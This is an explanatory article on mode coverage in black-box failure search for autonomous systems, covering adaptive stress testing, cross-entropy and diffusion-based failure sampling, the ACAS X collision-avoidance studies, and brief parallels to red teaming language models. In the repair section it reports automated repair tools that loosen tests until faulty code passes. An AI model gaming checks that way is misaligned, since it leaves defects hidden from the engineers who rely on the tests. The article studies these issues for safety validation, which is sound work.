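# Mode coverage in failure discovery: why searches return one kind of failure and how diversity can be measured

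## Failures, failure modes and black-box search

Most systems can fail in more than one way, and mode coverage is the extent to which a search for failures has found them. The term is used in automated testing, where engineers write a program that tries conditions on another system, usually in simulation, and keeps the conditions that make it fail. Engineers test autonomous vehicles, aircraft autopilots and robots this way. Developers of language models do much the same with prompts and call it red teaming. A search can return thousands of failures that may all be the same failure with slightly different numerical values.

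### The parts of a failure search

The system under test is the controller, policy or model whose failures the tester wants to find. A policy is a rule, often a trained neural network, for choosing an action from what the system observes. A disturbance is whatever the tester may vary to provoke a failure. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) simulated a car approaching one pedestrian at a crosswalk. The system under test is the car's driving policy, and the failure condition is a collision. At every time step, the tester can add noise to the car's sensor readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity, and can also set the pedestrian's acceleration, which makes six numbers per step. With no disturbance, the car stops and the pedestrian crosses safely.

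The disturbances in one run together form a single point in the disturbance space, and this space gets large quickly. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) added noise to six sensor readings of a simulated F-16 over 200 time steps, so each run is a point in 1,200 dimensions. Testers usually also need a model of how likely each disturbance is. Both studies use a normal distribution, which makes small disturbances more likely than large ones. In red teaming, the disturbance is a prompt, and the failure condition is typically that a person or a second model judges the answer to break some rule.

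A black-box search uses only the inputs and outputs of the system under test. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box when its inner model is unknown or too complex to reason about. A large neural network therefore qualifies even if the engineers have all its weights. The alternative is formal verification, which works from a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists, but often does not scale to large problems. A black-box search scales better, but although finding one failure proves that the system can fail, a run of safe trials only raises confidence that it won't. Testers can often measure how close each trial came to failure. In the crosswalk case, they can record the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, so that a near miss counts as closer to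 failure than a wide one.

In random search, also called Monte Carlo sampling, the tester draws disturbances independently from a fixed distribution, runs each one and keeps those that cause a failure. The method is simple but slow because it doesn't use earlier results to choose later draws. If a system fails once in a million runs, finding each failure takes a million runs on average. Random search is still a standard baseline. For example, the method in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other baselines on driving, manipulation and walking-robot tasks.

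Policy-gradient search uses earlier results to choose what to test next. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The program starts with an adjustable probability distribution over disturbances, draws a batch from it, tests the system on each disturbance, and gives a high reward to those that made the system fail. It then shifts the distribution so that disturbances with above-average reward become more probable and the rest less probable, and draws again. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO are variants of this procedure. In red teaming, the adjustable distribution is a language model that writes the prompts. When training goes well, most draws make the system fail after enough rounds.

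### Two senses of "failure mode"

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs" and gives the examples of a valve that does not open and an engine that does not start. This definition works well for a list of parts, but it is less helpful for deciding whether two collisions of the same self-driving car are one failure mode or two. Researchers decide this in two ways.

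In some papers, a failure mode is a region of the disturbance space where every disturbance causes failure, and safe disturbances separate it from any other such region. Delecki and Schlichting's team use the term this way when they test a controller that keeps a pendulum upright under random pushes. They count two failure modes, because the pendulum can fall left or right. When they projected the 100-dimensional disturbances onto a plane, they saw two separate clusters, one for a steady push in each direction. But regions can be hard to count, because nobody can look directly at a space with so many dimensions, and projections don't always show separate clusters. The same kind of projection showed none in two of the team's four robotics problems, the road intersection and the F-16.

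Other work groups failures by cause. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) look for failure modes that explain why a robot or vehicle failed, and explicitly exclude groups of recordings that merely look alike. One of their failure modes is a rear-end collision caused by insufficient following distance. A model that reads video and text writes an explanation for each failure, and a language model then sorts the explanations into groups. The method's weak point is the accuracy of the explanations. On a set of kitchen-robot failures that experts had already labelled, the best model's explanation matched the expert's in 76% of simulated videos and 57% of videos of real robots, as judged by a language model.

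The pendulum shows that the two senses can give different counts of failure modes. In the 2023 study by Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, which used a similar pendulum, the motor is too weak to bring it back once it leans more than about 0.5 radians (some 29 degrees) from vertical in either direction. The failures form two regions, left and right, but have one cause, the weak motor, and a stronger one would help on both sides. A tester who has seen only falls to the left has therefore found half of the failure modes when counting by region, but all of them when counting by cause.

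A single failure region can also have two causes. Suppose the crosswalk car hits the pedestrian whenever its sensors place them more than a metre too far to the left. In some of these collisions the tracking software loses the pedestrian. In others, with almost the same noise, it keeps track but the car brakes too gently, so fixing the tracker would not correct the braking.

Software testers face a similar problem when they use fuzzing, as they often do, to feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs until it crashes. They then have to work out how many bugs caused the crashes. *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives short code examples of both kinds of mismatch. In one, a single bad pointer crashes the program at any of three places, depending on a format value. In the other, two unrelated overflow bugs crash it at the same memory-copy call. Like a region of input space, the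 place of a crash is something the tester sees from outside, and it does not correspond one to one with the faults inside. The paper's 254,000 crashing inputs came from 39 bugs. Its method sorted the crashes into 48 groups, while other methods gave counts at least ten times as high.

In an ordinary program, two crashes can in practice be attributed to the same bug if one fix stops both. Neural networks have no faulty line to fix, so in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) used clusters of similar failures as a substitute for faults. They took the 2,880 images that one image classifier got wrong and grouped them by visual features and by true and predicted labels, which gave 187 clusters plus some images that fit no cluster. To check whether each cluster represented one fault, they retrained the classifier on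 its original data plus 85% of the images in one cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on images from other clusters. Across the ten largest clusters, retraining corrected 66.64% of the held-out images from the same cluster and 27.74% of the images in other clusters.

The gap is large, and a second network gave a similar one (69% against 29.80%). But it is weaker evidence for shared causes than its size suggests, because the images in a cluster resemble each other by construction, and training on an image tends to help with similar images whatever caused the original mistake. Clusters that were only regions would probably pass the same test. The improvement of more than a quarter on the other clusters also suggests that the 187 supposed faults are not fully separate.

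### The two-corner example

A problem with two numbers makes it possible to see everything at once. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, introduced it, and Delecki and colleagues adapted it to illustrate diffusion-based failure sampling, a method that trains a generative model to produce failures. The disturbance is a pair (x₀, x₁). Both numbers come independently from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails when

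|x₀| ≥ 3 and x₁ ≥ 3.

The points (3.2, 3.1) and (−3.2, 3.1) are failures, while (0.5, 4) is safe. On a plot, the failures fill the upper left and upper right corners. A safe strip six units wide separates them, where x₀ is between −3 and 3 and no value of x₁ causes a failure. The system therefore has two failure modes in the region sense. We can't count modes in the cause sense, because the example is only a formula, with no underlying mechanism that could be at fault. In a real machine, both corners could come from one fault that depends on the size of x₀ but not its sign, or from two unrelated faults, and a black-box tester would see the same plot in either case.

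The probability of failure takes one multiplication. A standard normal variable is at least 3 with probability 0.00135, and it is at least 3 in absolute value with probability 0.0027. Since the two numbers are independent,

P(failure) = 0.0027 × 0.00135 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁶,

or about 3.6 in a million. By symmetry each corner has half of that, about 1.8 in a million. Sinha and colleagues give the same total. The results table in the paper by Delecki and colleagues has 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, about ten times as much, which does not fit their own definition of the problem and is presumably a slip. At the correct value, random search needs about 274,000 draws per failure.

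Now suppose that two testers each run some faster search on this system, with 1,250 trials apiece.

| | Search A | Search B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Failures in the left corner | 0 | 500 |
| Failures in the right corner | 1,000 | 500 |
| Failure rate | 80% | 80% |
| Failure modes found | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The failure rate is the share of a search's trials that end in failure. In red teaming it is usually called the attack success rate. It describes the search, whereas the failure probability of 3.6 in a million describes the system under its ordinary disturbances. The two searches have the same failure rate but differ in mode coverage, because search B has found all the failure modes and search A has found half of them.

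How much that matters depends on the repair. If the engineers use search A's output to add a safeguard for the case where x₀ and x₁ are both at least 3, all 1,000 recorded failures will pass, but the system will still fail 1.8 times in a million, always in the corner that search A missed. If both corners had a common cause and the engineers fixed that cause instead, search A would have been as useful as search B.

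In less artificial systems too, a system that fails more often does not necessarily fail in more ways. Sinha and colleagues compared two simulated rockets that have to land on a pad in gusty wind. The second rocket missed the pad about ten times as often as the first (2.4 × 10⁻⁴ against 2.3 × 10⁻⁵), yet its failures were more concentrated. They also compared two programs that drive a racing car. The programs' average scores were almost equal (903 and 899) and gave no sign of a difference, but a projection of their failures showed two distinct modes for one program and a single mode for the other.

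### Two questions

Searches often end up like search A because testers look for more failures near the ones they have already found. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) identifies two obstacles to learning how a driving system fails: failures are rare, and they come in several modes of different nature. Searching near known failures helps with the first obstacle by finding more failures in a limited number of trials, but it makes the second worse because those failures are mostly of the kind already found. Optimisation methods for vehicles and robots tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). For language models, Tava (2026) similarly finds in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction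 in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* that reinforcement learning can make automated attacks more successful but less varied. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a search's output concentrates on one failure mode although others exist. Random search has no feedback that could cause mode collapse, but a tester who has only enough trials to find a handful of failures may still see just one mode.

A tester also needs a way to tell whether a search has missed any failure modes. The table above can include a row for modes found only because the example's failure regions are known in advance. When nobody has listed a system's modes, a tester can't count the missing ones. The tester who ran search A has 1,000 failures in the right corner and no others, which is also what a system with a single failure region would produce. Corso and colleagues ask when testing is complete, given that the number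 of possible tests is infinite. One measure they describe is dispersion, which is based on the gaps that a set of tests leaves in the space. But a set of tests can leave few gaps in the space as a whole and still miss a failure region that takes up less than four millionths of the probability.

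## The case for looking for the most likely failure

Search A in the two-corner example missed half of the failure modes, but a tester may have good reason not to mind. Before releasing a system, engineers first need to know whether it can fail at all, and one recorded collision shows that it can. They then need to know which failure to work on first, and the natural choice is the most likely failure or the most harmful one. On this view, a search is good enough if it finds that one failure.

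Falsification is the search for any disturbance that causes a failure, so called because one such disturbance disproves the claim that the system meets its safety requirement. The survey by Corso and colleagues distinguishes this from most-likely failure analysis. If x stands for all the disturbances in one run and p(x) for their likelihood under the tester's model, falsification looks for any x that leads to failure, whereas most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing x with the largest p(x).

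Falsification alone often tells engineers little, because extreme enough disturbances can make almost any system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. The collision is unavoidable, so the frequency of such swerves is what matters. Other falsification methods rank failures by severity, looking for the run that breaks the requirement by the widest margin. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, used both severity and likelihood to test the software that predicts an aircraft's path from its flight plan.

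### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failure. It dates from a 2015 conference paper, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, and is still in use, for example in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). The method treats each simulated run as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Here the agent is a program that works against the system under test, and its actions are the disturbances. A search goes as follows:

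1. The simulator starts from a fixed initial state.
2. At each time step the agent picks a disturbance. The simulator applies it, lets the system under test respond, and reports how likely the disturbance was.
3. The run ends when the system fails or when time runs out.
4. The agent adds up its rewards and uses them to pick disturbances in the next run.

The reward has three terms. At each step before the end, the agent receives the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood, which is lower for unusual disturbances. If the run ends in failure, it also receives a fixed reward R. If the run ends safely, it instead loses d, the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure. The total for a run is therefore

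G = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ) + (R if the system failed, −d if it did not).

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product p(x₁)p(x₂)…p(xₙ), and that product is the likelihood of the whole path, because the method assumes that disturbances at different times are independent given the state. The logarithm increases with its argument, so the path with the largest sum is also the most likely path. Every failure gets the same R, however bad it is, so failing paths differ in score only by their likelihood. If R is large enough for any plausible failure to outscore every safe run, the most likely failure path has the highest total.

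The size of R matters, as the two-corner example shows if the agent picks x₀ at the first step and x₁ at the second:

| Disturbances (x₀, x₁) | Outcome | Sum of log-likelihoods | Total if R = 0 | Total if R = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | Safe, d = 4.24 | −1.84 | −6.08 | −6.08 |
| (3.2, 3.1) | Failure | −11.76 | −11.76 | 88.24 |
| (3, 3) | Failure | −10.84 | −10.84 | 89.16 |

With R = 0, the agent scores higher by leaving the system alone than by making it fail. With R = 100, failures score highest, and (3, 3) scores higher than (3.2, 3.1) because it needs smaller disturbances. The miss distance helps the agent reach a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that without such a measure, an agent may learn to take only likely actions and never find a failure.

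In the original example, (−3, 3) and (3, 3) tie, so either corner is a correct answer. If the left corner began at −3.1 instead of −3, (3, 3) would be the only optimum and a perfect search would return it every time, although the left corner would still account for 42% of the failure probability. If the right corner were also only 0.05 wide, (3, 3) would still be the optimum, but 82% of failures would happen on the left. The most likely single path does not necessarily belong to the most likely failure mode, which weakens the argument for repairing that path first.

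### The aircraft study

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

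Each search began with one encounter between two aircraft, whose positions, speeds and headings came from a statistical model of US air traffic. The agent then influenced how the pilots flew for up to 50 one-second steps. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions from ACAS X, after five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the agent could not see, so the agent controlled it by picking a random seed for the simulator's random number generator at each step. Replaying the same seeds returned the simulation to an earlier point in a run, which allowed the agent to use Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds a tree of seed sequences and goes back more often to branches that have scored well, with a bonus for branches it has seldom tried. The search completed each run with random seeds and kept the best of the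 2,000 runs it made per encounter.

It found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison on the same kind of encounter, random search found none with equal computing time. The researchers sorted the failures by hand. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft up towards the other. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards its neighbour.

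The search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Some came from a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs to settle which one climbs and which one descends, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. All three then got the same vertical instruction and drew closer without separating in height. The developers already knew about the flaw and were working on it.

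These results contain several types of failure, but each search returned only one path, so the variety came from the 100 different starting encounters. For the 82 two-aircraft encounters where the search found no near collision, the researchers could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

The likelihoods are also only as accurate as the model of the disturbances. The sensors in this study had no noise, and the pilots never disobeyed for longer than the fixed delay. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, criticises validation studies of collision avoidance for giving little attention to sensor errors and differences between pilots. Lee and colleagues thought the sudden climbs and dives were rarer than their model implied, because real pilots get earlier traffic alerts that the simulator left out. A search for the most likely failure can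 therefore rank failures in the wrong order even when the search itself works perfectly.

### Comparing two systems

Differential adaptive stress testing examines where a replacement system does worse than the old one by looking for the most likely path on which the new system fails and the old one does not. It runs two simulators in parallel from the same random seeds, one with each system. The agent gains R if the new system fails and loses R if the old one does. It is also rewarded for bringing the new system closer to failure and keeping the old one further from it, as measured by miss distance. The total reward also includes the log-likelihoods of both runs.

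In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS succeeded. Each search took three hours on one processor. They kept the ten best paths from each search, 27,000 in all, and 28 of these contained a near collision. In one of them, ACAS X issued its instruction late while both aircraft were changing altitude quickly. Warning late spares pilots many needless alerts but leaves them less time to respond in such cases.

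The longer *Adaptive Stress Testing* article also reports the reverse search, for cases where TCAS failed and ACAS X succeeded. This search found 39 near collisions, which the article reports as 39.3% more than the 28 where ACAS X failed. However, paths that begin from the same encounter are not independent, so the number of encounters is a better comparison. The ACAS X failures came from 10 encounters and the TCAS failures from 22. Both counts favour ACAS X, as do much larger random simulations, in which it reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

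### The same failure again and again

Users of adaptive stress testing have complained that it keeps finding the same type of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians and used the search to find 25 failures. In all 25, the leading car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to it, which the car could not have prevented. With a changed reward, the search found other failures, in which cars braked too little for a pedestrian or followed each other too closely.

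Defenders of the method can answer that it did what it was rewarded for doing. Asking for more failures doesn't make it return other kinds. In the version of the two-corner example where the left corner begins at −3.1, every failure with x₀² + x₁² below 18.61 is more likely than any failure in the left corner. There are infinitely many such failures, all in the right corner, so a tester could ask for the thousand most likely failures and never see one from the left.

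This defence assumes that the repeated failure is the most likely one. Monte Carlo tree search is guaranteed to reach the optimum only as the number of runs grows without limit, and a search stuck on a less likely failure will also return the same failure repeatedly. The crosswalk study doesn't establish whether its search found the most likely failure or got stuck on a less likely one.

### Repair and repeat

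A better reply is that engineers should repair each failure before the tester searches again. The repair removes the old optimum, so the most likely remaining failure becomes the new one. In the modified two-corner example, a safeguard for the right corner removes 58% of the failure probability, and the next search returns (−3.1, 3). Two rounds therefore find both modes without a measure of diversity.

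Repairs also give information that a longer list of failures would not. If a repair for the right corner also fixes the left one, the two had a common cause. Some failures can be found only after a repair, because a simulated run stops at its first failure. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) reports this effect in code that sets up computing infrastructure. The code has to pass a validity check, a planning check and a policy check, in that order. When the language model GPT-4o could revise its failed attempts, validity failures fell from 27 to 8 and planning failures from 19 to 7, but policy failures rose from 9 to 14 because more of the code reached the policy check.

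Development teams already do something like this. Moss passed failures to the developers of the flight software so that they could fix them before release. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype for small drones, partly to guide changes during its development. But neither they nor the ACAS X researchers report repeatedly searching and repairing until no failures remained. The claim that this cycle reaches every mode has so far been argued but not shown experimentally.

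Repairing the most likely failure and then searching again takes at least one search and one repair for each separate cause. A plain search takes about half as long as a differential one, so searching the 2,700 aircraft encounters again after each repair would take about 4,000 processor-hours. Each repair may also break something that used to work, which a differential search can check for by using the old version as the baseline.

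Engineers' time is probably the larger burden, though automation may reduce it. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), a coding agent writes a repair program for each failure mode of a robot and tries it from one starting state. If the program succeeds, the agent tests it from other states in the same group. The agent also keeps successful programs for reuse. Collecting many failures before repairing anything can also save rounds. *RADIUM* (2024), for example, adjusts a robot's policy against a whole set of predicted failures at once. Collecting failures first gives up the main advantage of repair-and-repeat, because the set has to be varied from the start.

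The cycle stalls when a repair is incomplete. In the image-classifier experiment, retraining left about a third of a cluster's held-out errors uncorrected, and a new search could well return one of them. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes automated repair tools that produce one nearly identical patch after another while the defect remains, and tools that loosen the test until the faulty code passes. Loosening the test is worse for the tester, because the next search will then pass over the defect as if it had been fixed.

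Some failures can't be repaired or aren't worth repairing. ACAS X could guard against sudden dives by warning pilots earlier, but it would then issue more needless alerts, and its designers may reasonably prefer to accept the rare collision risk. In one three-aircraft encounter, an aircraft was caught between one below and another descending from above, and Lee and colleagues were unsure whether any instruction could have saved it. The pedestrian who walks up to a stopped car is an even clearer example. If such a failure is the most likely one, every later search will return it, and the tester will never reach the failures that engineers could fix.

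The solution is to exclude the failure from the search. In the differential study, the ACAS X team already knew about near collisions in which a pilot accelerates hard against an instruction, so Lee and colleagues added a large penalty for such paths. This takes less work than a repair, but someone has to recognise the failure and write a rule that describes it. A rule that is too narrow misses slight variations of the same failure, while one that is too broad also excludes failures the engineers would have wanted to see.

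## The case for sampling all failures in proportion to their likelihood

A search for the most likely failure shows engineers where to start, but not how often the system will fail or how much a repair would reduce that rate. Both figures depend on every failure mode and its probability. Suppose a regulator requires the two-corner system to fail less than twice in a million runs. A tester who knows only the right corner would estimate the failure probability at 1.8 in a million and pass the system, although the true figure is 3.6.

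The likelihood that adaptive stress testing reports for its best path is a probability density at a single point, whereas the probability of a failure mode is a total over all the points in it. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that readers can easily mistake these tiny numbers for very low risk. Some researchers therefore try to sample from the whole set of failures, so that each kind turns up as often as it would in use.

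### The failure distribution

The failure distribution is the tester's disturbance model restricted to the disturbances that cause a failure. If p(x) is the density of a disturbance x under that model, then

p(x | failure) = p(x) / P(failure) if x causes a failure, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by P(failure) makes the total probability equal to one. In the two-corner example, the density drops to zero in the safe strip and rises by a factor of about 274,000 in the corners. Each corner holds half of the probability. Most of it is close to the boundary, with 69% of failures having both |x₀| and x₁ below 3.5. With enough samples from this distribution, a tester can estimate each mode's share of the risk by counting the samples in that mode.

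Estimating P(failure) takes one more step, importance sampling. The tester draws disturbances from another distribution, q, that often produces failures, and counts each failure as p(x)/q(x) instead of one. The sum of these weights, divided by the number of draws, estimates P(failure). If q were exactly the failure distribution, the estimate would have no random error.

Lipkis and Agogino tried this on a simulated aircraft that gusts push sideways as it approaches a runway. The aircraft fails if it lands too far to the left or right of the centre line, which happens about 4.0 times in 10 trillion landings. They trained an adversarial agent for 25,000 runs from varied starting positions, and it learned to push the aircraft off on both sides. Ten million further runs, drawn near the agent's choices, gave an estimate of 3.3 in 10 trillion, with a standard error of 1.4 in 10 trillion. The estimate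 is 19% too low, but random search would have needed trillions of runs to find one failure.

When q leaves out a mode, the estimate is too low and may still look precise. In the two-corner example, draws centred on the right corner would give an estimate of about 1.8 in a million with a small standard error, because almost none would land in the left corner.

The failure distribution is hard to sample because failures are rare and often lie in several separate regions. High dimensionality makes this harder, because even the most likely failure is unrepresentative of the others. Under independent normal noise, the most likely failing path has almost no noise except where noise is needed to cause the failure, while nearly all failures that occur have ordinary noise throughout.

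### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method approximates the failure distribution with a simple one, usually a normal distribution. It measures progress by robustness, a number that falls as a run gets closer to failure. In the two-corner example, robustness is 3 minus the smaller of |x₀| and x₁, and the system fails when this is zero or less. The method draws a batch of disturbances, keeps those with the lowest robustness, and fits a new normal distribution to them, giving more weight to those more likely under the disturbance model. It then draws the next batch from the fitted distribution and repeats the process until most of the kept disturbances are failures.

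But a normal distribution has only one peak. Even if the method had a perfect sample of failures from both corners, the average of x₀ would be zero, so the fitted distribution would peak in the middle of the safe strip, with a standard deviation of 3.3 in that direction. It would reach both corners, but only 31% of its draws would fail. In practice the method doesn't start with a perfect sample. If an early batch happens to contain more near misses on the right, the fitted distribution moves right, and the next batch contains fewer on the left.

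Moss likewise notes that the method can get stuck in a local minimum and needs enough runs to fit its distribution well. Testers can use a mixture of two or more normal distributions, but then they have to guess the number of modes in advance.

### Tempered sampling and repair

*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to avoid choosing a simple shape. The sampler starts from one disturbance and proposes small random changes. It always accepts a change to a more probable point and sometimes accepts a change to a less probable one, so in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its probability. But a sampler that starts in the right corner and takes small steps won't cross a strip six units wide where the probability is zero.

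Tempering makes the crossing easier by introducing the failures gradually. Dawson and Fan give each disturbance x a cost J(x), which is higher for worse outcomes, and sample from a density proportional to

p(x) × exp(λJ(x)),

where λ rises from 0 to 1 over the rounds. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary disturbance model. Take the two-corner example with a cost of −5 times the robustness. At λ = 0, the point (0, 3) in the middle of the strip is 90 times as probable as (3, 3) in the corner. At λ = 0.3 the two are equally probable, and at λ = 1 the corner is about 36,000 times as probable. Samplers can therefore move between the corners in the early rounds and settle in both of them later. Dawson and Fan also run many samplers in parallel from different starting points, and they found that tempering wasn't always necessary.

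Their target differs slightly from the failure distribution because it has no sharp line between failing and safe runs and gives extra weight to severe outcomes. It also changes as the program repairs the system. In each round, the program first samples new designs that do well against the current set of failures. It then takes the best design and samples new failures for it, so the failures stay relevant as the design changes.

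They compared this with two other ways of optimising a design, one that used randomly drawn disturbances and one that changed each disturbance step by step to make the outcome worse. In two of the problems, keeping a group of drones in contact in the wind and running a power grid when lines fail, both alternatives produced designs that handled every failure that the method had predicted, but 100,000 random tests of the same designs showed a long tail of bad outcomes. Only the sampled failures gave an accurate picture of the worst cases. The random tests are a good check on common failures, but they would probably miss a mode that occurs once in ten million runs.

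The faster version of the method needs a simulator that supplies gradients, which show how a small change in each input affects the cost. A black-box tester doesn't have gradients. Dawson and Fan's gradient-free version also predicted the worst cases accurately, but it took more rounds to reach a good design on most of the problems.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Diffusion-based failure sampling still treats the system as a black box but replaces the normal distribution with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise. In training, a program adds random noise to examples in many small steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to reverse each step. The trained network can then turn fresh noise into new examples, and their distribution can have several peaks without anyone specifying how many.

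Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a version of the paper that adapted the two-corner example, give the network a second input, the robustness that the disturbance should produce. Training goes as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 disturbances from the disturbance model, simulate them, and record their robustness. Train the network on these pairs, and set a threshold that half of the runs fall below.
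2. Pick target values at random between the threshold and the failure level. Ask the network for a disturbance that fits each target, and simulate the results.
3. Lower the threshold so that half of the new runs fall below it, but never below the failure level. The most complex problem uses 30% instead of half.
4. Add the new runs to all the earlier ones. Retrain the network on every run in this collection whose robustness was no higher than the threshold at the start of the round.
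5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the failure level. Then ask the network only for failures.

In the two-corner example, the first threshold is about 3, because half of ordinary draws have x₁ above zero, and those draws have a robustness of 3 or less. The network therefore learns at first from runs that are far from failure. The threshold reaches zero after about four rounds, compared with eight without the robustness input.

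Keeping the earlier runs probably helps preserve modes. The cross-entropy method fits each distribution to the latest batch, so a mode that is missing from one batch can disappear permanently. When earlier runs are kept, examples of that mode stay in the collection as long as their robustness is low enough. But no step compares a mode's share of the samples with its true probability. If one round produces too many failures on the right, the next round trains on the surplus.

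### The five-problem comparison

Delecki and colleagues tested the method on five problems: the two corners, the pendulum, the F-16, a car crossing an intersection while another vehicle turns into its lane, and a spacecraft landing on a pad. In the last two, noise affected the sensor readings. They compared the method with a cross-entropy method that used a mixture of two normal distributions, and with adaptive stress testing, which they ran with PPO instead of tree search. Every method got the same number of simulations (50,000 for the two simplest problems, 100,000 for the rest) and five runs with different random seeds.

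To learn what the true failures looked like, they collected 1,000 failures per problem by random search. This took 2 billion simulations for the lander, 20,000 times the budget of the methods being compared. They then drew 1,000 samples from each trained method and measured its failure rate and its coverage, the share of reference failures with at least one of the method's samples nearby. The table gives averages over the five seeds.

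| Problem | Numbers per run | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy | Coverage, stress testing | Failure rate, diffusion | Failure rate, cross-entropy | Failure rate, stress testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two corners | 2 | 0.980 | 0.257 | 0.108 | 0.896 | 0.182 | 0.868 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 0.901 | 0.473 | 0.116 | 0.795 | 0.599 | 0.337 |
| Intersection | 96 | 0.879 | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.568 | 0.877 | 0.851 |
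| Lander | 400 | 0.876 | – | 0.031 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.912 |
| F-16 | 1,200 | 0.981 | 0.341 | 0.002 | 0.687 | 0.424 | 0.410 |

Adaptive stress testing had the highest failure rate on the lander and the cross-entropy method had the highest on the intersection, but only 3% and 6% of the reference failures, respectively, had one of their samples nearby. For the diffusion method, the figure was almost 88% on both problems. The diffusion method was also faster than adaptive stress testing on the lander (7.2 hours against 9.2) and the F-16 (7.6 against 12.9), though the cross-entropy method took less than an hour on each.

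The two-corner result suggests that inflexibility is only part of the cross-entropy method's problem. About 73% of draws from two normal distributions, one fitted to each corner, would be failures, and they would include both modes. The method's average was 18%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between seeds, so it usually did not find this fit. On the pendulum, its coverage was close to a half and barely varied between seeds, as would be expected if it found only one direction of fall each time.

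A method can have low coverage without missing a separate mode. The F-16 failures showed no separate clusters, so adaptive stress testing's coverage of 0.002 can't come from choosing one cluster over another. Its failure rate averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.49, about what two successful runs and three unsuccessful ones would give. Even the successful runs must have produced failures from a very small part of a single region.

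Coverage is also a weak test of whether a method samples modes in the right proportions. With 1,000 failures in each set, a sampler that put 84% of its failures in one of two equally likely modes would still have an expected coverage of about 0.87 if it matched the shape of each mode. The same paper also reports different coverage for the diffusion method on the two corners, 0.980 in the main comparison and 0.839 in the test of the robustness input, and doesn't explain the difference.

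### From a fixed start to real planners

In those five problems, every run began from the same state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* extends the method to an intersection where the two vehicles start at varying positions and speeds, using a separate model for each direction the other vehicle may come from. The advantage over random search varied widely with that direction. When the other vehicle came from the south, random search found 1,028 failures in 707 million simulations, while 21% of the diffusion model's samples failed. When it came from the north, only 0.48% of the model's samples failed after 90 hours of training, about six times the rate of random search.

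The cross-entropy method, here with a single normal distribution, found no failures in the south case. In the north case, its failure rate was higher than the diffusion model's 1.3%, but its coverage was 0.48, compared with 0.90 for the diffusion model. It produced too many failures of a rare kind and too few of two common kinds. In the west case, the diffusion model's coverage was only 0.43, and the cross-entropy method's was 0.24.

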